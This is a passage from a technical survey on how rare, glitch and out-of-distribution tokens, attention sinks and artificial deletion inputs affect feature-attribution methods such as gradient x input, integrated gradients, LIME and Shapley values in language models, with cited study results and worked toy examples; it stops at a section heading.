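In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found that rare words have larger embeddings than frequent ones in BERT. They ranked words by frequency in Wikipedia and computed the average length (norm) of the embedding vectors in each group. It was 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words, 1.04 for the next 400, 1.22 for the rest of the top 5,000 and 1.45 for the rarest group. The average distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours also rose, from 0.77 in the most frequent group to 1.30 in the rarest.

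In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a LLaMA-type language model with about a billion parameters. The average norm rose steadily from rare to common tokens. As training continued, the norms of rare tokens shrank while those of common tokens grew.

*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) also found that rare words have smaller vectors than frequent words, in 500 sentences from each of the English, Spanish and Arabic Wikipedias. But it measured the vectors that the model computes for words in context, whereas gradient × input normally uses the embeddings that enter the first layer.

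Part of the disagreement may come from how a model stores its embeddings. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) distinguish models that use separate embedding tables for reading and predicting tokens from those that use one table for both. With separate tables, a token's input embedding is trained only when the token occurs in the text. Otherwise it stays near its initial value, which is usually small, or shrinks if training uses weight decay. With a shared table, every prediction also updates the embeddings of tokens that were not the correct answer, pushing them away from the vectors the model typically produces. BERT has a shared table, which is consistent with its large embeddings for rare words. However, this explanation combines separate studies, none of which varied only whether the table was shared and compared the embedding norms.

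Anyone with access to a model's weights can easily compare the norm of the outlier's embedding with those of the other words. A high gradient × input score deserves more suspicion if the norm is several times the usual one and the gradient is small.

### Under-trained and glitch tokens

A rare word can be made up of common tokens, because tokenizers split a string such as "xqzvt" into fragments that are usually common in other words and have well-trained embeddings. Findings about rare tokens don't apply to such fragments, although their combination is still unusual.

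The opposite problem is a token that is in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in training, which Land and Bartolo call an under-trained token. Such tokens arise because developers often build the tokenizer from different texts than they use to train the model. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which some tokenizers keep as one token. Researchers call an under-trained token a glitch token if it makes a model behave strangely.

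Land and Bartolo selected the 2% of tokens in each model's vocabulary whose embeddings most suggested under-training, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. This test confirmed 20 of 639 candidates in Llama 2 7B, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For the open model OLMo, whose training data are public, Land and Bartolo's measures correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in training.

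Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, used a looser criterion and gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B one attempt at repeating each token. It failed on 6,425 of 32,000 tokens, or 20%. The two results are not directly comparable because the number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test used.

Because their embeddings are small, glitch tokens should get low gradient × input scores if nothing else changes. But a glitch token can strongly affect the output, and a low score would then hide that effect. Zhang and colleagues measured attention weights and the values inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. In Llama 2, these differed between glitch tokens and normal tokens, mostly in the later layers, and Qwen and Mistral models gave similar results. The study did not compute importance scores, so the claim that low scores can hide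 a glitch token's effect is an inference from the gradient × input formula and these measured differences.

### Why training gradients do not settle the question

The other factor in gradient × input is the gradient. Results on the gradients of rare tokens also seem to conflict, but they concern gradients during training.

Jaiswal and colleagues derive an upper bound, proportional to a token's frequency, on the total signal its embedding receives in training. They expect a training run on 200 billion tokens to give about 1,660 updates to a token from their rarest group and 1.66 billion to one from their most common group. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, trained a small recurrent network to classify reviews and tweets. The aggregated gradient fell as token frequency rose, so rare words appeared to receive the larger signal.

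The two studies add up gradients differently. Jaiswal and colleagues square the size of each gradient $g$ before adding, whereas Java and colleagues define their measure as the size of the sum:

$$\sum \|g\|^2 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \Big\| \sum g \Big\|$$

In the second measure, opposite gradients cancel. Suppose a common word gets a gradient of 0.1 in 500 positive reviews and −0.1 in 500 negative ones, while a rare word gets 0.1 once. The common word has the larger total by the first measure (10 against 0.01), but the rare word has the larger total by the second (0.1 against 0). The two findings can therefore both be correct, though the models and tasks also differed.

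An explanation uses the gradient of one output on one text, taken after training, so the number of times a token occurred in training does not directly affect the calculation. A rare token may still have an unusually large or small gradient, but these studies did not measure the gradient that explanations use.

### Integrated gradients between real texts

Integrated gradients feeds the model vectors that lie between the baseline and the real text, such as one 30% of the way to "wonderful". These vectors don't correspond to any word, so the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs that no text could produce.

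The running example shows how much this can matter. Let $u$ be the position of "wonderful" on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real word, and $t$ the same for the string. Two invented functions give exactly the right probabilities for all four versions of the review:

$$f_1 = 0.50 + 0.45u - 0.20ut, \qquad f_2 = 0.50 + 0.45u - 0.20ut^3$$

They differ only between the real texts. In $f_2$, the string has little effect until its embedding is almost complete. The following table gives the score of "wonderful" first and that of the string second:

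| Method | Scores for $f_1$ | Scores for $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.35 and −0.10 | 0.35 and −0.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.25 and −0.20 | 0.25 and −0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 and −0.10 | 0.40 and −0.15 |
| Gradient × input | 0.25 and −0.20 | 0.25 and −0.60 |

The two methods that use only the four texts give the same scores for both functions. Integrated gradients shifts 0.05 between the words, but its scores still add up to 0.25. Gradient × input triples the string's negative score, because the output changes steeply just before the real text.

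Researchers have proposed several paths that stay closer to real language. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the line, then looks for a word near each one. Both methods depend on finding suitable words. Li and colleagues found that rare words are widely spaced in BERT, which suggests that suitable words are harder to find for an outlier than for "wonderful", but they did not test either method.

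The standard method moves all words at once, so the path used to score "wonderful" also passes through points where the string is only partly present. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) proposes moving one word at a time while keeping every other word at its real value. A word's score then equals the fall in output when the baseline replaces that word, which is 0.25 for "wonderful" and −0.20 for the string under both functions. The scores no longer depend on the function's shape between the texts, but they also no longer add up to the difference in output from the full baseline.

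### LIME and effects that words have only together

LIME's linear model has one weight per word and none for combinations of words. The string in the example acts only by weakening "wonderful", so the fit has to split this joint effect between the string's weight and the weight of "wonderful".

If all four versions of the review count equally, the best fit gives "wonderful" a score of 0.35 and the string −0.10, the same as their Shapley values. The fit is off by 0.05 for every version. For the full review, it predicts 0.80 instead of 0.75. LIME usually gives more weight to versions closer to the original, which changes the scores. If a copy with one word missing counts half as much as the full review and the copy with both missing counts a quarter as much, the scores become 0.32 and −0.13. As the weight of the copy without both words approaches zero, they approach the leave-one-out scores,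 0.25 and −0.20. A narrower weighting therefore gives the string a more negative score, even though the classifier has not changed.

These numbers come from the least-squares formula, not from an experiment. They don't account for the randomness of LIME's sampling or for how oddly a classifier may react to texts with missing words.

### Preferences for certain tokens and positions

An outlier may also rank first because a model and an explanation method together favour its form or position. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such preferences by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that the labels did not depend on the tokens. They recorded which token scored highest in each test sequence. Without a preference, all positions and all types of token would rank first about equally often. They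 measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1.

All six explanation methods favoured particular punctuation marks in a dataset where every sequence contained each mark once, in random order. With ModernBERT, the strength of this preference was 0.56 for the plain gradient, 0.34 for gradient × input, 0.23 for LIME, 0.22 for a version of SHAP, and 0.18 and 0.21 for two versions of integrated gradients. Gradient-based scores also favoured certain positions. The preferences varied somewhat between training runs, but a statistical test ruled out random noise as their only cause.

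This experiment used common tokens and classifiers that had learned nothing useful, so its results do not indicate how often an unusual string would rank first in a film review. They do show that a high rank is weak evidence without a comparison. A study of outliers could put a common neutral word in the outlier's position and check whether it scores as highly.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights have their own version of completeness, because they always add up to one. If an outlier receives weight $\alpha_o$, the other words must lose exactly that amount, whether or not the model's output changes:

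$$\alpha_o + \sum_i (\alpha_i' - \alpha_i) = 0$$

If an outlier receives weight $\alpha_o$ and the other words' weights stay in the same proportion to one another, each of those weights is multiplied by $1 - \alpha_o$. For example, an outlier with a weight of 0.60 would reduce the weight of "wonderful" from 0.75 to 0.30. Similarly, a rationale model that must select a fixed number of words has to leave out another word if it selects the outlier.

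Transformers normally give large attention weights to some meaningless tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes attention sinks as tokens that receive a very large share of attention but carry little information. In BERT, these are mainly the markers that the tokenizer adds at the start and end of a text. In generative models, they are mostly the first token, separators and words with little meaning. A common explanation is that sometimes nothing in the text is relevant to a layer, but the layer still has to distribute its attention, so the leftover attention goes to the sink.

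*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attention concentrates on the first position. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. The study counted the heads that gave the first position an average weight above 0.3 in Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens. In three models whose tokenizers add a start marker, the share was 93% to 99%. Without a marker, it was 93% and 92% in two Llama models, 82% in Qwen2 7B and 73% in Pythia 1B, but only 3% in Mistral 7B.

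An ordinary word can thus become a sink just by coming first. In generative models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token gives all its attention to itself. When Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token to do the same, the share of heads in which it was a sink rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. If a review started with "xqzvt" and the tokenizer added no marker, the string would probably have a high attention score in most of these models. "The" would probably also have a high score in the same position, so the score would not show that the model had reacted to the string being unusual.

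Repeating a token can produce several sinks. Kiya and colleagues repeated one random token and then inserted a different one, in sequences without a start marker. In Llama 3.2 3B, the repeated tokens before the inserted token became sinks, and the effect faded after it. A text that opens with a long row of exclamation marks might have a similar effect, but the researchers used artificial sequences and found weaker, less regular effects in two of their five models.

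Sinks often coincide with massive activations, a few extremely large numbers in a token's internal vector. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced these activations to a single layer in each model they examined. In this layer, the vector of the affected token, usually the first, becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. The attention sinks appear in the next layer. In Qwen3 4B, the enlarged vector was almost the same for different inputs, so a large attention weight on it reveals little about the particular text. But researchers disagree on whether sinks only absorb surplus attention. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks carry information about the whole input and influence what the model generates.

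It is less certain that a rare word in the middle of a text becomes a sink. Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. In a Qwen model, they found attention values mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In a Mistral model, the values were around 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. However, they prompted the models to repeat the token, which makes it the most relevant part of the text. The same token would be irrelevant in a film review and could receive quite different attention.

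Sinks can also affect methods that do not report attention weights. *ADAG* (2026) traces the activity of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B back to the input tokens. In later layers, the start marker received most of the score. The researchers suspected an attention sink and removed the marker from their input scores. The marker is easy to remove because its position is known, but removing it can make the remaining scores look less stable. If the marker holds 0.90 of the attention and the other weights are rescaled to add up to one, an outlier's weight rises from 0.02 to 0.20. An outlier that became a sink itself would be harder to handle, because someone would first have to show that its high score did not reflect a real effect on the output.

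## Unusual inputs that the explanation method itself creates

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley sampling all run the model on copies of the text with words missing. These copies can be as unlike the training data as a review containing "xqzvt", so the output may change because the copy is unusual as well as because the word is missing. This can distort the scores even when the original text contains no outlier, and it makes the effect of a real outlier harder to isolate.

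### How much the scores depend on artificial inputs

Leave-one-out compares the real text with copies that have one gap each, while LIME's copies lack half of the words on average. For Shapley values, the share of artificial inputs follows from the formula. All sets of $s$ other words together have the weight

$$\binom{n-1}{s}\cdot\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

so every set size counts equally. In a text of 20 tokens, the comparison between the full text and the text without the word has only 5% of the weight. The other 95% goes to comparisons between two artificial inputs.

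*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much deleting words reduces the accuracy of BERT classifiers on three tasks. Deleting one token, as leave-one-out does, lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, while LIME's copies, which have many words deleted, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of this loss is expected because the deleted words carried information. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the label unchanged, whereas importance scores do. Still, strange inputs seem to be a much bigger problem for LIME than for leave-one-out.

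In principle, a leave-one-out score has two parts. Let $f^*$ be the output of a comparable model that had also learned from texts with gaps:

$$a_i = \underbrace{f(x) - f^*(x_{\setminus i})}_{\text{loss of the word}} + \underbrace{f^*(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus i})}_{\text{response to the gap}}$$

In the clean review, "film" scores 0.10 because deleting it lowers the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.85. If a model trained on sentences with missing words would give "The was wonderful" 0.94, then 0.09 of the score would come from the broken grammar and only 0.01 from the missing word.

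An outlier complicates this further. With $x'$ for the text that includes the outlier, the change in the score of another word is

$$a_i' - a_i = \big[f(x') - f(x)\big] - \big[f(x'_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

Only the second bracket contains artificial inputs. For "wonderful" this bracket is zero, because the classifier gives both "The film was" and "The film was xqzvt" a score of 0.50, so the whole loss of 0.20 comes from the real texts. But suppose the combination of a missing word and a random string lowered the classifier's score for "The was wonderful xqzvt" to 0.45. "Film" would then score 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 and outrank "wonderful", which scores 0.25.

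### Confident predictions on meaningless remnants

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied what happens as more words are removed. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the word with the lowest importance score, recomputes the scores, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance with gradient × input, which picked the same words for removal as leave-one-out. They also tried removing other low-scoring words to find even shorter inputs that kept the prediction.

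If the scores identify what the model relies on, the words left after input reduction should be important. In one example, the model had to use a paragraph to answer a question about what Tesla had spent Astor's money on. Input reduction shortened the question to the word "did", but the model still chose the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, input reduction left 2.3 words of a question about a paragraph, 2.3 words of a question about an image, and 1.5 words of a sentence whose relation to another sentence the model had to judge.

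With the remnants, crowdworkers' F1 on the questions about paragraphs fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the questions about images fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When choosing between a remnant and an equally long random selection of words, they picked the remnant only about half the time.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since standard training does not make models uncertain about meaningless text. However, confidence may have stayed high because the model relied mainly on the paragraph rather than on the word "did", like the model that Ju and colleagues tested without questions.

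A strange remnant does not always mean that the explanation was wrong. In a question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model's confidence hardly changed. A person needs this word to know which team is meant, but the model did not need it, so the word's low importance score was correct. Feng and colleagues therefore call this a failure of the model.

The scores were also unstable. In a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, the word "advertisement" went from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest after the removal of one word, which had itself scored lowest. This is close to the reverse of the outlier problem, because removing a seemingly irrelevant word rearranged the scores of the others. One example, from a text that was already missing a word, is not enough to tell how often this happens.

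As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further so that they would be uncertain about the remnants. They maximised

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label, $\tilde{x}$ a remnant, $H$ the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and $\lambda$ the weight of the second term. Accuracy on normal texts stayed almost the same. The average remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words for questions about paragraphs, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for pairs of sentences.

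### Replacing confidence with conformity

Three of the same researchers tried a different solution, which leaves the trained network alone and replaces the quantity that leave-one-out measures. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, save the internal vectors that each layer computes for every training example. For a new text, they find the 75 training examples with the most similar vectors at each layer. Conformity is the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class $y$:

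$$c_y(x) = \frac{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ in class } y}{\text{all neighbours of } x}, \qquad a_i = c_y(x) - c_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

For example, a network with five layers has 375 neighbours per text. If 360 of the neighbours of "The film was wonderful" are positive, and 210 of the neighbours of "The film was" are positive, then "wonderful" scores 0.96 − 0.56 = 0.40.

Predicting from the neighbours was about as accurate as using the usual output layer. On film reviews with an average of 20 words, the new scores highlighted 3.7 words, compared with 5.8 for ordinary leave-one-out. The researchers also put "terribly" in front of positive adjectives in 66 reviews, as in "terribly impressive", and ranked all the words from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.7 with ordinary leave-one-out, close to the most negative, and 7.9 with conformity.

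These results show that the scores are more plausible, meaning they agree better with human readers, but not that they are more faithful. Strictly speaking, the scores explain the neighbour-based classifier instead of the original one. Wallace and colleagues also report that conformity sometimes highlights nothing when a review expresses its opinion in several ways, because no single deletion changes the neighbours.

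Another weakness of conformity for outliers is that it counts which class the neighbours belong to but ignores how far away they are. A review with a random string could land far from all training examples and still have a conformity of 1 because all its neighbours are positive. Wallace and colleagues expect conformity to handle noisy inputs better than confidence does, because the neighbours at several layers would all have to change. However, their tests of the importance scores did not include random strings.

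### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual objection to artificial inputs too weak. The objection is that when the output falls, nobody can tell whether the cause is lost information or the input's unfamiliarity. Hase et al. argue that, for a given trained model, the cause is clearly the removal of the word. The $f^*$ in the formula above belongs to a different model with different training data, so it cannot show that the score is wrong for this one.

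Their own objection concerns what readers expect. Most people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike anything in training, however, the output depends heavily on factors that the data did not settle, such as the random initialisation of the weights and the training settings. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, leave-one-out replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder that never occurred in this training:

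$$a = f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask})$$

The second term, the mask's probability of "positive", is the same for every word, and the dictionary did not influence it. If that probability is 0.30 after one training run and 0.60 after another, a word with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.65 in the first run and 0.35 in the second, although both models give the word the same probability.

By this argument, a score can be correct about the effect of a deletion and still mislead its reader. The argument depends on an assumption about readers that Hase and colleagues did not test. They also leave open how strongly initialisation affects scores in practice.

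They did compare five ways of removing a word. Applied to "film" in the clean review, these work as follows:

| Way of removing "film" | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "The was wonderful" |
| Mask token | The review with a placeholder instead of "film" |
| Zero vector | The review with an all-zero embedding for "film" |
| Attention mask | The full review, but no token can draw information from "film" |
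| Marginalisation | Many reviews with likely words instead of "film", whose outputs are combined |

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks, then measured accuracy after removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random using several methods. Every method removed the same words, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were. Accuracy was highest with mask tokens and attention masks. With BERT on film reviews, it was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and often more than 10 points lower with marginalisation than with the best method.

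The poor result for marginalisation raises doubts about using accuracy to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Filling gaps with other words can lower accuracy by adding false evidence, even when the text looks natural. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" in a film review can produce "The film was terrible", a normal sentence that misrepresents the original review.

### Training on texts with gaps

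Hase and colleagues recommend also training the model on the artificial inputs. They add a second copy of each text to the training data, keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens, and give it the original label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six tasks, but made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens. The differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared.

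Training of this kind also gives the output on an incomplete text a clear meaning. With $x_S$ for the words that remain, the usual training loss is lowest when

$$f(x_S) = P(y \mid x_S)$$

so a perfectly trained model would output the probability of the label given only those words. A leave-one-out score would then measure how much evidence the removed word adds to the rest. In practice, copies that keep at most half of the tokens do not directly cover leave-one-out, which removes only one, so the model has to generalise from heavily thinned texts and complete ones.

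Feng and colleagues' remedy could conflict with this aim. If input reduction shortened the clean review to "wonderful", the second term in their formula would push the model's prediction towards 50%, although "wonderful" alone is good evidence of a positive review. Training with the original labels instead would leave the model confident. Feng and colleagues did not use film reviews, so this example is inferred from their formula.

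Both remedies change the model, so neither can be used to explain a model already deployed. They also prepare the model only for missing words, not for outliers. A classifier trained on thousands of reviews with words removed may still respond unpredictably to "xqzvt".

### Filling the gap with likely words

Input marginalisation tries to avoid gaps without retraining the model. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use BERT to predict which words could stand in the gap, and average the classifier's outputs over them:

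$$\bar{f}_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w}), \qquad a_i = \log_2\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} - \log_2\frac{\bar{f}_i}{1 - \bar{f}_i}$$

Here $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with word $w$ at position $i$, and $p$ is BERT's probability for that word. To save time, the method skips words with a probability of 0.00001 or less.

Their example is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma would score about 2.5 on the formula's scale, which is high for a punctuation mark. The probability is 0.977 when "a" replaces the comma and 0.457 when "not" does. BERT assigns "not" a low probability in that position, so this version has little influence on the average.

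Across 500 explanations, words that people had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when zero vectors replaced them. Kim and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to lower a model's confidence, which would make irrelevant words look important. But in experiments by Feng and colleagues, confidence often stayed high when only meaningless fragments of the input remained, which has the opposite effect of making relevant words look unimportant.

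Pham and colleagues found a basic flaw in the method. The average includes the original word, so a word that BERT can easily guess is mostly compared with itself. If $q$ is the probability that BERT gives to the original word and $\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$ the average output for all other words, then

$$f(x) - \bar{f}_i = (1 - q)\,\big(f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. Even if every other word BERT could put in its place reversed the classifier's prediction, the resulting difference could not exceed 0.021. Likewise, "hot", "air" and "balloons" each score close to zero in a sentence about hot air balloons, because BERT can predict any one of them from the other two. The scores of these words stayed near zero even after the researchers randomized the weights in the classifier's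 final layer.

This affects many words, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the task. Leave-one-out with plain deletion also agreed better than marginalisation with the words people marked, with an F1 of 0.534 against 0.519 on film reviews and 0.232 against 0.093 on long paragraphs.

Filling the gaps with words from BERT helped LIME somewhat more. LIME's scores did slightly better in tests that retrain the classifier without the top-scoring words, but agreed slightly less with human markings. The larger benefit fits the finding that LIME's thinned copies of the text reduce accuracy much more than single deletions do.

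### What marginalisation would do to an outlier

None of these studies applied marginalisation to outlier tokens, so the effects described here are inferred from the formula. BERT would almost never guess "xqzvt", so $q$ is close to zero and the string keeps nearly all of its score, while predictable words around it lose most of theirs. A random string could therefore stand out more than it would with leave-one-out, even if it affected the classifier no more than its neighbours did.

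The string could also change the scores of other words without affecting the classifier. Suppose the classifier ignores the string and outputs 0.95 with "wonderful" and 0.50 on average with other words in that position. If BERT gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.20 in the clean review, the difference in output is 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. If adding the string lowers that probability to 0.02, the difference rises to 0.98 × 0.45 = 0.44. The explanation is then unstable because the string changed the predictions of BERT, which only fills the gaps.

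The effect may be the opposite for rare words that the tokenizer splits into fragments. If the other fragments make a missing one easy to guess, each fragment would score close to zero, as with "hot air balloons", even if the whole word matters a lot. Kim and colleagues describe a version that removes several tokens together. Removing all of a word's fragments this way should avoid the problem.

### Tests of faithfulness use the same inputs

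Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on artificial inputs, so an explanation can do well on these tests simply because it was built with the same kind of input. Pham and colleagues showed this with a measure that removes the highest-scoring words one by one and records the average output, where lower is better. When the test deleted words from film reviews, leave-one-out with deletion scored 0.424 and marginalisation scored 0.473. Marginalisation did better, with 0.492 against 0.507, when the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Kim and colleagues had used this kind of replacement test to support their method.

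Hase and colleagues found that training a model on text with gaps can reverse which explanation method performs better. On pairs of sentences, they compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always secures the prediction. Anchors had the lower sufficiency loss for normally trained models (11.9 points against 20.0 for LIME), but LIME had the lower loss for models trained on gaps (27.1 against 31.0). Trying many random sets of words and keeping the best one beat both methods. In normally trained models, this search found sets that preserved the model's full confidence, which fits the earlier result that many remnants get confident predictions.

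Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, scored words with integrated gradients and replaced them with a token for unknown words, starting with the highest score, until the predicted class changed. If $m_k$ is the share of tokens they had to replace in text $k$, their measure over $K$ texts is

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k$$

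A BERT and a RoBERTa model detected toxic Wikipedia comments about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but the fidelity of their explanations was 30.4% and 11.8%. RoBERTa's prediction never changed when words were removed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. More than 90% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa's low fidelity may therefore reflect sensible model behaviour rather than poor explanations.

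The predicted probability also does not fall steadily as more words are replaced. For "The beautiful images and solemn words", the probability of "positive" fell from 99.1% to 71.7% after the three highest-scoring words were replaced. Also replacing "The" and "and" raised it to 94.8%. In short film reviews, two replacements were enough to move the model's internal vectors far from those of normal reviews. Crothers and colleagues conclude that measures based on such replacements can be used to compare explanation methods on one model, but should not be used to rank models by interpretability.

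They also measured fidelity on texts altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words until the model changes its prediction. Fidelity was higher than on clean texts for seven of the eight models, and for BERT on film reviews it rose from 49.1% to 69.0%. The misspelled word usually scored highly, and replacing it restored the original prediction. An influential outlier can make explanations look more faithful by this measure, whereas the string in the running example lowered comprehensiveness. The texts were all successful attacks, so ordinary typing errors may not have the same effect.

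### Realistic replacements

More recent tests replace words with text that fits the context. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained separate language models as editors. The editor rewrites the 10% of tokens that an explanation method ranks highest, aiming to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the share rises in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50%. An explanation counts as more faithful if the editor needs fewer tokens to change the prediction.

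They checked whether the altered texts were still normal for the model under test. They counted a text as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. Mask tokens made 93% to 99% of film reviews unfamiliar to an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Attention masks made 63% to 81% unfamiliar, and the editors 1% to 11%. Attention masks had been among the best methods for BERT in the tests by Hase and colleagues, so no single way of removing words suits every model.

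Hardly any altered text counted as unfamiliar to a version of Gemma trained specifically to classify reviews, whichever method produced the text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as evidence that the model had become robust. But they also cite research showing that such training makes models worse at recognising unusual text, so the check may have missed text that was unfamiliar.

The explanation methods ranked similarly whichever editor was used. For the instruction-tuned model, the other replacement methods produced rankings that agreed poorly with one another. But the differences between explanations were small. On film reviews, one of the editors had to change 40.8% of the tokens with leave-one-out, 44.7% with integrated gradients and 44.8% with random scores. As Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge, an editor may exploit a shortcut in the model, and then a small number of changes does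 not prove that the explanation was good.

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, use realistic texts to compute the scores themselves. Their method, XPROB, replaces LIME's thinned copies with edited versions of real reviews from the opposite class. It inserts words from the text under explanation one at a time, wherever they best fit the neighbouring words, and then fits a linear model as LIME does. A collection of 20,000 reviews supplies the probabilities. For a word $w$ between a left context $l$ and a right context $r$, it maximises

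$$\frac{P(w \mid l)\,P(w \mid r)}{e^{d}}$$

where $d$ grows with the number of words that $w$ replaces.

To test stability, Cai and colleagues put the same adjective and noun into five similar restaurant reviews and measured how much the two words' importance scores varied. The classifier gave almost identical outputs for all five reviews. They averaged the results for adjectives over 200 combinations. ABELE and XPROAX are earlier methods that use a neural network to generate the texts.

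| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Deviation relative to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.441 | 0.109 | 25% |
| ABELE | 0.139 | 0.062 | 45% |
| XPROAX | 0.441 | 0.148 | 34% |
| XPROB | 0.551 | 0.082 | 15% |

ABELE has the smallest absolute deviation only because its scores are small. XPROB is the most stable relative to the size of its scores. Generating realistic texts does not by itself guarantee this stability, since XPROAX also generates them but varies more than LIME.

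All the words in this test were common, and XPROB's rules suggest that it would fail on a true outlier. XPROB rejects an insertion if the word never occurs next to either context in the collection. A string such as "xqzvt" that is missing from the collection could therefore never enter the edited reviews. The linear model would have no data to estimate the string's effect, and a score of zero would mean only that the method had not tested it.

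### Models trained for their own explanations

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a model's training to cover the alterations that its explanations use, and applies this to a whole language model. The company Guide Labs trained its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens in normal text, which it says makes "feature-removal baselines in-distribution by construction". In the company's own evaluation, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

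In the basic form of this training, each token is masked with a probability $t$ that varies from text to text. If all values of $t$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probability that exactly $k$ of $n$ tokens are masked is

$$\binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^{n-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every number of gaps is then equally common, from a complete text to an empty one. This range includes the texts with a single gap that leave-one-out creates and the nearly empty texts that Shapley sampling creates. The thinned copies used by Hase and colleagues cover only part of it.

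Masking in training would improve the score of an outlier more than the scores of the words around it. When a mask replaces "xqzvt", the model receives a normal review with one masked word, as it did in training, so its output is reliable for at least one of the two texts being compared. Leave-one-out scores "wonderful" by comparing two texts that both contain "xqzvt", and training on masked versions of normal text does not prepare the model for either of them.

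## Tests that insert irrelevant or decisive words

Inserting words is the most direct test of how explanations treat outliers, because the researcher knows which words were added and can control how important they should be. In a deletion test, nobody knows beforehand how much each word affected the model. An explanation should give irrelevant added words little or no importance, but it should rank added words first if the researcher has trained the model to base its answer on them. Words that are irrelevant to the task can still affect the model, however, and then a high score is correct.

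### Adding text that the explanation should skip

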